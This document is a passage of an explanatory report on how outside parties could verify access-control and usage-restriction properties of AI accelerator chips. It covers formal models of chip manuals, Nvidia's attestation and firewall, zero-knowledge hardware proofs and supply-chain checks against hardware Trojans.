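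The researchers also found a few errors in the manuals. Sockeye found a known flaw in a highly privileged operating mode on Ryzen, but the researchers believe AMD's manual describes the hardware incorrectly.

The researchers proved four fairly narrow claims. On the ThunderX-1, software can use the data-compression engine without letting it overwrite unrelated memory. On the Pico 2, each of two configurations protects an area of memory from the less trusted parts of the chip. For one of these, the researchers also proved that a particular series of register writes takes a freshly started chip into the safe configuration, which matters because a configuration could be safe but impossible to reach.

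The proof on the Zynq comes closest to what a regulator who distrusts the owner's software would want. The chip has a setting that decides which world controls its DMA (direct memory access) engines, which copy data without involving the processor. It also has a lock that freezes this setting until the next restart. The proof shows that a suitable configuration with the lock set isolates an area of memory indefinitely, even if privileged software has bugs. But the owner can restart the chip, so something has to set the lock again every time.

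The checks ran on an Apple laptop. With Rosette, the faster of the two main solvers, each part of each proof took between 0.7 and 15.1 seconds, and the searches for bugs took from about a second to nine minutes. The other solver, CBMC, was usually slower and sometimes did not finish within 15 minutes. Proofs were generally quicker than bug searches because induction considers only one step at a time. Some searches worked only with help from the researchers. The most general one on the Zynq ran out of time, but it found the problem within two minutes once they restricted it to a single DMA channel.

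Bachelor's and master's students wrote many of the models. Most had little experience with formal methods or this kind of chip. They could start modelling within a few weeks, but the complexity and vagueness of the manuals slowed them down. Writing a meaningful proof took more skill, which is partly why only three of the eight platforms have one.

Sockeye is fast partly because it leaves things out. Its models assume that each request finishes before the next one starts, so they could not represent the fault LeMay and Gunter reported, in which a component changed its request while the network was busy. Sockeye also can't express that something will eventually happen, such as a lawful request getting through.

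### The Jetson's overlapping regions

The Jetson TX2 is the only one of the eight platforms with an Nvidia GPU, though that GPU is older and far smaller than those in AI data centres. It was the hardest platform to model. The researchers found its manual "highly ambiguous throughout", especially about how the many components interact, and the platform's model is more than twice as long as any of the others.

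One difficulty is memory protection. Firmware on the Jetson can reserve parts of the memory by marking them as secure under TrustZone, placing them in a special region for protected video, or defining general-purpose "carveouts". The manual doesn't specify which rule applies where these areas overlap, so even if each mechanism works correctly by itself, nobody can tell from the manual who may read an address that belongs to two of them. Overlapping protected ranges cause trouble often enough to have their own entry on MITRE's list.

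Sockeye found that incorrect software settings on the Jetson might bypass TrustZone, and that in some cases they do. An outside party could insist on a configuration without overlapping regions, but would then have to know every way the chip can define a region. A data-centre accelerator has more control processors and more kinds of memory traffic than the Jetson, so the same method would need a much better manual to give clear answers.

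### When the manual and the chip disagree

The Pico 2 has a DMA engine with its own security level. According to the manual, a privileged program in the non-secure world can set that level. From this description, Sockeye correctly derived that such a program could get around TrustZone. When the researchers tried this on a real Pico 2, the chip ignored the attempts to change the level, so the hardware was safer than the manual implied.

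One of the two Pico 2 proofs therefore assumes that only the secure world can set the level. This contradicts the manual but matches the researchers' test results. It was probably the right choice, but it makes the proof depend on tests, which cannot cover every state the chip might be in.

The researchers discovered this error because Sockeye produced a counterexample, which they could try on the chip. If the manual had instead described a protection that the chip lacked, Sockeye would have produced a proof. A proof contains no sequence to test, so the mistake could have gone unnoticed for years. The researchers acknowledge that the method is limited in this way because it proves properties of the chip as the manual describes it. They suggest testing the hardware with large numbers of unusual inputs or proving that the RTL behaves as the model does, though the proof would require access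 to the RTL.

The researchers list seven assumptions behind their results:

- The manual describes what the hardware actually does.
- The person who wrote the model understood the manual correctly.
- Wherever the model simplifies a component, it still allows everything the real component could do.
- The parts left out of the model do not matter for security.
- Sockeye translates models correctly into the solvers' input languages.
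- The solvers give correct answers.
- The compilers and operating system used along the way work properly.

The last three are the same for every chip, so confidence in them can grow as more people use the tools. Running two solvers on the same model also gives some protection against a mistake in either. The others have to be judged again for each chip. A foreign buyer who suspects a hidden control would probably object most to the fourth, because a maker that had added a secret register would be unlikely to describe it in the manual.

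### How a chip can show its settings

Even with a perfect model, an outside party does not know which configuration a given chip is in. It cannot rely on the owner to read out the registers, because the owner could report false values. Chips have three features that can help.

Secure boot ensures the chip runs only firmware its maker has signed, and lock bits keep the settings in place after that firmware has loaded them. With attestation, the chip reports which firmware it is running and signs the report with a key the owner cannot read.

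An attestation and knowledge of the firmware can together reveal a setting that the chip never reports. Suppose version 7 of the firmware for the one-bit gate always sets L to 1 and locks it, and the chip attests that it started with version 7. An outside party who has read version 7 can conclude that L is 1. They could not conclude this if version 7 left L unlocked or took its value from a file that the owner can edit. The outside party therefore needs the firmware's source code, or the word of someone who has studied it, as well as the attestation.

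The component that performs attestation must also work correctly. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11835* describes a flaw disclosed in 2026 in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips. If someone modified the firmware after it was checked, attestation could still report the original version.

### Nvidia's confidential computing

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already have secure boot and attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data during processing, even from the company that runs the computer. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for confidential computing on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the main processor encrypts, and data stays encrypted on its way to the GPU.

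In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) confirm Petrie's inference that the GPU runs only firmware signed by its maker, and add that the hardware prevents changes to this firmware until the next reset. They also write that "immutability and formal verification provide the foundation" for a root of trust, but the white paper doesn't list the properties Nvidia has proved or the assumptions behind the proofs.

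The most detailed outside account comes from Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, who pieced together how the system works from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on H100 GPUs. Attestation works roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. At start-up, the GPU combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to produce another key, which it uses to sign reports.
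3. A program called the verifier sends the GPU a fresh random number, which has to appear in the report so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 records. Each includes a hash of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
5. The verifier checks the chain of certificates up to Nvidia's own root certificate and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked.
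6. The verifier downloads the expected hashes for that version of the software and compares them with the report.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, but the hash does not reveal the data. If all the hashes match, the verifier knows that the measured components are as Nvidia expects, but not what any setting is. Someone who knew exactly which values went into a hash could check them by recomputing it, but Nvidia has not published that information for every record.

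Nvidia also generates the expected hashes with each build of the driver and of the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the graphics card), and distributes them from its own servers. It describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic, unmodified and working as intended. The confirmation is independent of the machine's operator but not of Nvidia, which made the chip, signed the firmware, issued the certificates and supplied the expected hashes. This may be enough for a regulator who trusts Nvidia and worries about the owner, but it gives very little assurance to a foreign buyer who worries about Nvidia.

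### What the attestation leaves out

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every claim the verifier can return about a GPU after checking a report. Most concern the check itself, such as whether a certificate has expired or a signature is valid. The table compares the list, as it stood in April 2026, with what an outside party might want to know.

| Question | Reported by the attestation? |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU, and which one? | Yes |
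| Which driver and VBIOS versions does it report? | Yes |
| Do the measured components match Nvidia's expected values? | Yes, as a pass or fail |
| Is secure boot on? | Yes |
| Are the debugging facilities off? | Yes |
| Which switches does it connect to? | Optionally |
| What values do the access-control registers hold? | No |
| Where is the GPU? | No |
| What is it computing, and for whom? | No |

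The debugging entry is useful, and the entry on switches could give some evidence about the size of a cluster. But a regulator could not use anything on the list to check whether a usage restriction was in force, because Nvidia designed the system for customers who need to protect secrets, not for regulators. The list may also lag behind the products. Its entry on GPU architecture still named only Ampere and Hopper, although Nvidia's white paper had covered confidential computing on Blackwell since August 2025.

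The "driver version" entry is easy to misread. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that attestation still succeeded after they modified the kernel driver, the software on the host computer that controls the GPU. According to a reply, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses (permanent settings burned into the chip) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but does not check the kernel driver directly, so the main processor's attestation has to cover it. The user also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements independently, but the reply did not address this.

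An attestation report may also be out of date if the configuration changes after start-up. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, and Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* calls it "typically a one-time startup event". The firmware cannot change before the next reset, but the values in unlocked registers could. An outside party could rely on a start-up report only if it knew that all the relevant registers were locked by then, or that the firmware never changes them.

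Settings that are meant to differ between chips pose another problem. For some of its networking products, Nvidia publishes expected values only for measurements that stay the same across machines and configurations, according to its *TPM Reference Measurements*. A usage restriction might well vary by chip, for example if each had its own licence period or permitted location. Someone would then have to publish the expected values for each case, and it is not obvious that this should be the chip's maker.

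Confidential computing also has a different threat model. It protects the customer from the machine's operator, whereas a usage restriction may have to hold against both. The customer's own verifier checks the report, and Gu and colleagues note that the user can then choose to put the GPU into its ready state. This resembles offline licensing in that the GPU waits for approval before it works, but the approval comes from the person the licence would restrict. Nertney and Mandakolathur place sophisticated physical attacks outside the system's scope, although an owner has years to attempt them.

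Some of the protections could interfere with a restriction. In full confidential mode, the GPU disables its performance counters because they could reveal what the customer is doing. O'Gara and colleagues list such readings among the ways to meter a chip's use. A meter inside the GPU might still be able to use the counters, but an outside inspector could not. Lost performance should be less of an obstacle to keeping the mode on. In Nvidia's tests with a large language model, the mode reduced each GPU's output by 1% to 7.5%.

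### The firewall on the H100

The H100 has an on-chip firewall. Normally, an administrator of the host computer can reach the GPU's control registers through a 16-megabyte window of addresses. Confidential mode turns on the firewall, which blocks most of this access.

Gu and colleagues measured the effect by reading the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in total. With confidential mode off, about 8% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations still gave a non-zero value. The filter hides almost everything, but a zero could come from a blocked register or from an address with nothing behind it. A test that only reads also cannot show which registers accept writes.

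The researchers could not say what the 1,042 locations do because Nvidia has published no documentation explaining each control register. They ask Nvidia to explain the registers and why they must stay accessible. Even basic facts about the design are uncertain. For example, according to a talk at an Nvidia conference, one of the GPU's security processors handles attestation, but according to Nvidia's patents, a different one does.

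Sockeye therefore has no register description to work from on the H100. The Jetson's manual was ambiguous, but the researchers could mark the unclear parts with `any`. For the H100, almost the whole model would have to be `any`, and no useful property could be proved. Nvidia could change this by publishing a register manual without releasing the RTL, as it has done for the Jetson.

### Joining the model to the running chip

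Sockeye's developers suggest, as future work, having the tool read the important registers and memory locations of an existing platform and work out what protection that configuration gives. No known public work has since done this or connected a formal model of a chip's configuration to that chip's attestation.

An engineer could check their own machine by reading the registers, but an outside party would also need the chip to sign the values. That party would then have a signed list of settings, a model of what the settings do and a proof that they enforce the rule. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs do not yet have public register descriptions or signed register values.

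## Giving outside parties evidence they can check themselves

Nvidia's engineers have register descriptions and source code that outsiders lack, so they could prove a good deal about a GPU's access control. But if Nvidia keeps the proof private, a regulator or foreign buyer has to take the company's word. This problem was central to a 2025 dispute between China and Nvidia.

### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a data-centre GPU that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. On 31 July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip and told it to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. After Nvidia denied the allegation, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a commentary demanding "convincing security proofs".

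Neither side published anything that a third party could check. The regulator released no technical findings. Nvidia's denial may well be true, but a company would have issued the same denial if it had hidden a backdoor, or if its managers didn't know that someone had put one there. Outside testing could not settle the question either. The H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, which has register locations that Gu and colleagues could read but not explain. These may be harmless, but nobody outside Nvidia can show that they are.

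Better evidence might not have changed China's behaviour, since Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. It would have been more useful to buyers elsewhere, who had no way to judge between the two accounts.

### A true proof of too weak a property

Even a published proof can mislead someone who reads only the result. Suppose the maker of a chip with offline licensing announces a correct proof that the usage allowance rises only when the chip receives a licence with the regulator's valid signature and the chip's own identity number. This property does not require the licence to be new. If the designers had forgotten to include the record of used licences, the chip would still satisfy the property and the solver would report no fault, but a single licence could keep the chip running indefinitely. To notice the omission, someone has to compare the property with the rule it is meant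 to express.

Assumptions need the same attention, because a solver can prove anything from contradictory ones. An outside party therefore needs the exact property, the assumptions, the allowed configurations and the number of cycles the proof covers. A company could release all of these and still keep its RTL secret, though signal names might reveal a little about the design.

### Five ways to share a proof

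There are five main ways to give outsiders something they can check, and they differ mostly in who gets to see the design.

| Route | What the outsider sees | What the outsider takes on trust | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the source, properties and proof scripts | Everything about the published block | The proof tool and the unpublished parts of the chip | The secrecy of that block |
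| Review under a non-disclosure agreement | The reviewer sees the design, and everyone else sees a conclusion | The reviewer | Full control over who has read the design |
| Certification by an accredited laboratory | A certificate, a list of claims and a summary report | The laboratory and the body that issues the certificate | Access for the laboratory, and time and money for each version |
| A proof certificate | The property, a description of the circuit and every step of the proof | A small checking program and the translation of the circuit into logic | The secrecy of the circuit |
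| A zero-knowledge proof | The property and the result of a cryptographic check | The cryptography and the way it encodes the circuit | A lot of computing time, and hints such as the circuit's size |

All five concern the design, so somebody still has to connect it to the manufactured chip.

### Publishing the enforcement block

Mehmedagić and colleagues published their modified OpenTitan together with the properties and scripts for the UPEC-OI proof. The proof took less than a day on a desktop computer, so another group could realistically repeat it. That group could also add a property the researchers left out, remove a doubtful assumption or insert a fault to see whether the proof fails. None of the other routes gives every outsider that much freedom. But rerunning the scripts requires the right proof tool, which may be an expensive commercial product, and people who can interpret the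 results.

Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to be similarly open. Their design goals include having no hidden means of surveillance or control, having no intentional security flaws, and letting third parties verify that the system works as expected. Publishing only the guarantee processor's design would do a maker little commercial harm, because an accelerator's value lies in its speed rather than in the part that checks the rules.

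Openness can conflict with resistance to tampering. Petrie and Aarne note that enforcement logic spread throughout an accelerator may be harder to disable physically but also harder for outsiders to audit, so they suggest putting the guarantee processor in dedicated blocks. Enforcing the rules with firmware on a proprietary chip would be quicker, but they expect auditors to have more trouble confirming that the firmware works as intended.

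### Confidential review and certification

A company that won't publish its design may still show it to a few people under a confidentiality agreement. Sockeye's developers signed such an agreement to get the ThunderX-1 manual, and they still announced the vulnerability they found. A stricter agreement could have kept the finding from the owners of the affected equipment. Confidential review suits a domestic regulator, which can have legal duties and powers of its own. It is harder to arrange with a foreign government, because the chip company could not easily enforce the agreement, and the company's own government might not want the design to leave the country.

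Encryption does not fully solve this problem. The industry standard IEEE 1735 lets a supplier encrypt a design so that a customer's software can process it but the customer can't read it. Liu, Judson and colleagues (2026) point out in *BlindMarket* that this approach relies on a trusted software supplier, and that attacks have exposed weaknesses in commercial tools that use the standard.

In certification, a government-accredited laboratory does the review. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, the maker usually writes a "security target" that states what the product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions. The laboratory checks the product against this document, and a certification body issues the certificate. The standard has seven assurance levels. Level 6 requires a formal model of the security policy. Level 7 also requires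 formal descriptions of the security functions and the high-level design, with a proof that the two agree, but it does not require a proof about the RTL.

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, is narrower. Accredited laboratories test, among other things, how a module protects its keys, who can operate it and, at the higher levels, how it responds to tampering. None of the standard's four levels requires a machine-checked proof of the circuits. A FIPS certificate could support the claim that a chip checks licence signatures properly and protects its keys, but it would not show that no other component can write to the meter.

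Certificates are useful to people who can't read a proof, but any weakness in the claims the maker chose weakens the certificate. A certificate also covers only one version, so each update to a flexHEG's rules might need another evaluation. Countries in the main Common Criteria agreement generally recognise one another's certificates only up to level 2, and China is not a member, so a level 7 certificate from an American or European body would have had no official standing in the H20 dispute.

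Nvidia already works with certifiers in its car business. According to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia drives Ada and SPARK into driverless cars*, the testing company TÜV SÜD has certified Nvidia's operating system for cars to ASIL-D, the strictest level of the car industry's functional-safety standard. That standard covers malfunctions but does not address owners who want a restriction to fail.

### Proof certificates

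A proof tool is a large program and may contain bugs of its own. Many tools can therefore write down their reasoning as a proof certificate, which a much smaller program can check. The one-bit gate gives a short example. To prove that the gate blocks B's read while L is 1, the solver assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Either the gate blocks the read or L is 0. (This describes the circuit.)
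2. L is 1. (This is the assumed configuration.)
3. The gate does not block the read. (This is the supposed violation.)
4. The gate blocks the read. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the violation is impossible.

Each new line comes from a rule called resolution. If one line contains a statement and another contains its negation, the rule removes both and joins whatever is left. The checking program only has to confirm that the first three lines match the problem and that each later line follows from two earlier ones, regardless of how the solver found the proof. An invariant such as "L is 1 and T is at most 511" can also serve as a certificate, because it is much easier to check than to find.

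Certificates have become a normal part of hardware verification. The Hardware Model Checking Competition, in which research groups compare their tools on shared problems, made them mandatory in 2024. With a certificate, an outside party no longer has to trust or buy the maker's proof tool. But the outsider still needs a description of the circuit, because the checking program has to compare the certificate's first lines with the real circuit. Certificates are therefore a good addition to published source or a confidential review, but they don't help an outsider who can't see the design.

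### Checking a proof about a hidden circuit

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. A hardware company could use one to show that its secret circuit has a particular property. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to ease the conflict between regulators who need to check a system and suppliers who want to protect their designs.

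Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, describe a complete method for small circuits. The designer wants to show that a secret circuit always produces the same outputs as a public specification. The designer first finds an ordinary resolution proof that the outputs can never differ, then runs a protocol with the outsider. It works roughly as follows:

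1. The designer sends the outsider cryptographic commitments to the circuit and the proof. These hide the contents but stop the designer from changing them later.
2. The designer reveals the part that describes the public specification, and the outsider confirms that it is correct.
3. The two sides check that every line of the proof follows from two earlier lines and that the last line is a contradiction. The outsider does not see the lines.
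4. The designer proves that the hidden description of the circuit does not contradict itself, and that it is connected to the specification only through the shared inputs and outputs.

The hidden checks rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. The protocol gives every basic statement a number and turns each line of the proof into a polynomial that equals zero at the numbers of its statements. A line with statements 1 and 2 becomes (x − 1)(x − 2), and a line with statements 1 and 3 becomes (x − 1)(x − 3). These two polynomials are equal only when x is 1. If the outsider picks x at random from an enormous set, the check will almost certainly catch a false claim that two polynomials match, and the outsider will learn nothing about the polynomials.

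The last step stops a dishonest designer from hiding a contradiction in the description of the circuit. Earlier protocols assumed that everyone could see the formula and only the proof was secret. If the formula is secret too, the designer could include both "L is 1" and "L is 0" in the description and then seem to prove anything, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

Shen and colleagues tested the protocol on 37 small circuits. The table gives some of the results, with size measured in clauses (the lines that describe the circuit).

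| Circuit | Clauses | Lines in the proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit adder | 58 | 1,225 | 3.3 seconds |
| 4-bit multiplier | 246 | 16,250 | 53 seconds |
| 5-bit multiplier | 436 | 100,619 | 7 minutes |
| 6-bit multiplier | 683 | 667,234 | 69 minutes |
| AES S-box, which substitutes one byte for another during encryption | 700 | 236,862 | 83 minutes |
| 8-bit finite-field multiplier, used in cryptography | 538 | 1,582,909 | 166 minutes |

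Each extra bit in the ordinary multiplier made the protocol eight to ten times slower. Running time depends more on the length of the proof than on the size of the circuit, so the finite-field multiplier took twice as long as the larger S-box. The basic protocol reveals the length of the proof and the approximate number of gates. An optimised version cut the time for the S-box to 29 minutes but reveals more about the structure of the proof. Even with that optimisation, the 4-bit and 5-bit multipliers took about 2,500 times as long as they did with an ordinary solver.

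Equivalence is a stronger claim than a single property and closer to what a foreign buyer wants. If a block's logic exactly matches its public specification, it cannot contain an additional hidden function. But checking equivalence requires a complete specification. Writing one is easy for an S-box, whose function is already public, and probably manageable for a small enforcement block, but not for a whole GPU. The tested circuits also have no memory. Shen and colleagues suggest handling larger designs by checking the logic between registers one piece at a time.

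Berrang and colleagues can prove that a system that changes over time will eventually do something, such as a network connection leaving its waiting state. A cloud company could want such a proof about its lawful requests. Within two hours, their general method handled about 2¹² states, the number possible in a circuit with 12 bits of storage. A second method reached about 2²¹ states, but only for systems whose rules fit a restricted arithmetical form. The examples were communication protocols and a scheduler, not chips. The specification and part of the proof are public, and Berrang and colleagues warn that in an extreme case these could be enough to reconstruct the secret system.

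BlindMarket hides the property as well as the design. The supplier and the customer jointly run a solver on their combined data, without either side seeing the other's input. BlindMarket verified 12 of 13 hardware designs, up to an agreed number of cycles. But its security assumes that both sides follow the protocol, and a supplier who submits malformed data might get a wrong result accepted. That assumption may be acceptable between companies that hope to do business, but a regulator who suspects the maker needs protection against cheating. A regulator also has less reason to hide the property, since the rule it comes from is normally public.

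The largest demonstration so far is *ZSafe* (Liu, Parker and Luo, October 2026), which proved in zero knowledge that secret hardware designs satisfy safety properties, which state that something forbidden never happens. It proved 90% of 69 test problems within an hour. The problems were adapted from the 2024 competition and had up to 300,000 gates. By Petrie's size estimate, one of his security blocks would have roughly 10,000 gates, well within this range. Circuit size is only a rough guide to difficulty, as the multipliers show, but it no longer looks like the main obstacle for a small enforcement block.

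The encoding also needs checking. *Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits* (2023) explains that if the encoded statement differs from the intended one, the proof "may not quite prove what is expected". The work uncovered two bugs in a library for building such encodings. An outsider who cannot see the design has fewer chances to notice such a mistake, so the encoding software should be public. No known public work has used any of these methods to prove a usage restriction on an AI accelerator.

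### What Nvidia has published about its firmware

Nvidia has described its use of formal verification on GPU firmware in some detail. The fullest account is *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, a case study by AdaCore, which supplies the tools. SPARK is a programming language that lets engineers state what code must do and then prove that it does it.

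In late 2018, a small Nvidia team spent three months converting nearly all the code of two programs from C to SPARK. One was a root of trust for several security processors, and the other resized protected regions, a task close to access control. Nvidia began using SPARK on selected firmware in 2019, and has since used it for code that starts the GPU, checks that firmware is authentic and installs updates.

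The proofs vary a lot in strength. Many show only that the code has no runtime errors, such as writing past the end of a memory buffer. Attackers often exploit such errors, so ruling them out is valuable, but a program without them can still accept a licence it should reject. James Xu, who managed GPU software security at Nvidia, estimated that about 70% of common vulnerabilities can't occur in SPARK. Many access-control mistakes would fall in the remaining 30%, because they are errors of logic. For some components, Nvidia also proves that the code matches a specification. AdaCore names Nvidia's root-of-trust software as one example, but the case study does not include the specifications, so a reader can't tell how much they require.

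Xu also said the proofs help when outside auditors ask whether they need to read the code for common errors, because Nvidia can tell them, "You don't need to look at the codebase." That answer is reasonable for a customer who trusts Nvidia and wants to save time, but an outside party in the position of China's regulator would have to take Nvidia's word for something it has no evidence of.

More recent accounts give the scale of the work but don't let outsiders inspect it. The abstract for Nvidia's 2025 DEF CON talk, *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?*, describes the architecture as proprietary, with 10 to 40 small control processors in each chipset. Bristol, writing about the talk for AdaCore, says Nvidia uses SPARK to verify selected components of these processors' firmware. Nvidia has published a document on its SPARK development process, but it covers how to meet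 a car-safety standard and does not contain the GPU firmware or its proofs.

Gu and colleagues found that the firmware for the GPU's security processors is closed, so outsiders cannot rerun the proofs. Nvidia has released the source of only its kernel driver and some attestation software. Testing is a partial substitute. The thesis *Binary lifting and formal verification of control algorithms in embedded firmware* explores fuzzing Hopper and Blackwell firmware, including modules written in SPARK. Fuzzing can find faults that the proofs did not cover, but it can't confirm the proofs.

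Intel has shown that a chip company can release more. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (Beyer, Chien and colleagues, 2026) applied six automatic analysis tools to the firmware behind Intel's Trust Domain Extensions, which isolate confidential virtual machines. The tools often could not parse or support common firmware code. According to Intel's *From Benchmarks to Proofs*, the company and its university partners have published all the verification tasks, the code that sets up each proof and the simplified models of the hardware. Other researchers can therefore reproduce the tools' failures and work on them.

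### Nvidia's argument against built-in controls

Nvidia denies that the H20 has built-in controls, and it also objects to such controls in general. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that no secret backdoor is a good one, because hackers and hostile governments will try to use it too. He compared proposals for kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that was designed to give the government access and turned out to have security flaws. He also rejected the comparison with phones that their owners can locate or wipe remotely, arguing that the owner controls those functions, whereas a kill switch in a GPU would be a permanent weakness outside the owner's control.

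The flexHEG proposal, which Petrie and Aarne had published in April, contains a partial answer. Anyone could read the source of the guarantee processor and check the proofs about it, so the controls would not be secret. Updates would need signatures from several parties, so no single company or government would control them. If the rules required both an American and a Chinese signature, for instance, neither government could add a remote shutdown by itself. This would give a foreign buyer much stronger evidence than a denial, provided the buyer could also confirm that the chip contains the published design.

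It does not answer everything Reber said. An open control is one more thing to attack, and a fault in it could affect every chip that has it. For some uses, Petrie and Aarne also want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently when it detects tampering. A false alarm could then destroy a lawful owner's hardware, and they list rare false alarms only as a design goal. Shared control over updates also would not stop a government that issues the licences from refusing to renew them. Preventing this would require shared control over the licences too, which might leave the regulator unable to enforce its own rule.

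## From a verified design to a manufactured chip

A buyer can read a guarantee processor's source code and rerun its proofs, but the proofs apply to the chip the buyer receives only if every step from source code to silicon preserves the proven behaviour.

The table follows a design from its RTL to a data centre.

| Step | Result | What could make the chip differ from the proof | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
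| Synthesis | A netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them | A software fault, a tampered file or added test circuitry | Equivalence checking |
| Placement and routing | The layout file | The same problems, often at an outside contractor | Equivalence checking |
| Mask making | Masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip | A change to the file or the masks | Signed hashes and controlled handling |
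| Fabrication | Silicon wafers | A change inside the factory, or a defect | Microscope images, electrical measurements and tests |
| Packaging | A finished chip with its own keys | A swapped part or the wrong keys | Identity numbers and attestation |
| Delivery | A chip in a server | Swapping or tampering on the way | Signed handovers and examination of the package |

A proof tool can check the first two steps. From the masks onwards, an outside party has to rely on records and measurements.

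### Equivalence checking

*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for a German government cybersecurity agency, traces who handles a design at each stage. During synthesis, software builds the circuit from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits suited to a particular factory's process. Some chip companies do synthesis, placement and routing themselves, while others send the design to an outside design house, which then has full access to it.

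Engineers also add circuitry at this stage that was not in the original RTL. Scan chains, for example, connect a chip's internal registers to a test port so that the factory can look for defects. They also give access to registers that the access-control logic is supposed to guard. Companies often encrypt the port or destroy it after testing, but a proof about the original RTL doesn't cover the port in either case. An outside party should therefore ask whether the proof is about the design before or after engineers added the test circuitry.

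Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically. In the earlier one-bit gate, the RTL lets a read from B through when B requests one and L is 0. The synthesis software might build this from a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 0. The software would connect one input to L and the other to the inverse of B's request.

| B requests a read | L | Output of the RTL | Inputs to the NOR gate | Output of the NOR gate |
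|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

The outputs match in all four cases, so the two circuits are equivalent. A real block has too many cases to list, so the tool uses a solver to search for one in which the outputs differ. The tool usually pairs the registers in the two descriptions first, then compares the logic between registers piece by piece. This is much easier than finding an invariant for a security proof, and it works on much larger designs.

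The check has a gap where the RTL leaves some behaviour undefined, because the tool may accept anything the netlist does in those situations, including something malicious. To close this gap, Sisejkovic and colleagues propose that designers specify what the circuit does in every possible state. An outside party can also repeat the access-control proof on the netlist, which would reveal a change that broke the property.

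In a study finished in January 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues found both commercial and open-source tools for comparing RTL with a netlist, only commercial tools for comparing a netlist with a layout, and no tools for comparing a layout with a chip. An outsider would therefore have to trust a commercial tool for the second comparison. The third is harder because an equivalence checker needs two mathematical descriptions, and the layout file is the last one produced. Someone would first have to recover a description from the chip by taking it apart layer by layer, photographing each layer and reconstructing the circuit, which can take several months for a complex chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, lists matching a scanned chip to its source code among the problems that still need research.

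### Masks, packages and shipments

Most chip designers own no factory, and *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, notes that this is especially true for the most advanced chips. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the designer sends the layout to an outside factory, the file must arrive unchanged, nobody may tamper with the masks or wafers, and the factory must follow the layout exactly. One person with access to the files might be able to make a malicious change without the cooperation of the whole factory.

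To protect the file on its way to the factory, the designer can sign its hash, which the factory then compares with the hash of the file it received. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip manufacturing trade association SEMI, describes a more ambitious version in which signatures and hashes link the design files, the factory's records and the finished silicon. These records make problems easier to trace. But nobody can compute a layout's hash from a piece of silicon, so the link between a chip and its design file still depends on someone's signed statement that the chip was made from that file.

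After fabrication, the factory or a contractor tests the chips, writes keys and permanent settings into them, and seals them in packages. Mistakes at this stage could matter as much as a change to the circuits, because a chip with correct licence-checking logic will still accept licences from the wrong authority if it holds the wrong public key.

Manufacturers can give each chip a unique electronic identity number to detect swaps. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a newsletter article by nacicankaya about the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, describes a proposal for every company in the supply chain to sign this number when it hands the chip on. A laboratory can also examine a package for signs that someone has opened and resealed it. These checks can establish that a chip is the one that left the factory, but not that the factory built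 what the designer sent.

### What a hardware Trojan is

Researchers usually describe a hardware Trojan as a trigger that responds to some event and a payload that then does the harm, such as leaking a key or shutting the chip down. A regulator would worry about a Trojan that weakens a usage restriction, and a foreign buyer would worry about one that adds an undisclosed control.

Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed hardware Trojan outside research, though they point out that a company that found one in its products might keep quiet. The best-known suspected case is a Syrian radar system that failed to warn of an air strike, but this remains speculation. Academics have designed many Trojans and had some manufactured. Public knowledge about detection therefore comes from Trojans that researchers made themselves, which may not resemble those a government would insert.

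### Comparing real chips with their layouts

Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented the main published test, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, at a security conference in 2023. They took four chips, each from a different generation of manufacturing technology, and checked whether they could find small differences between the chips and their layout files.

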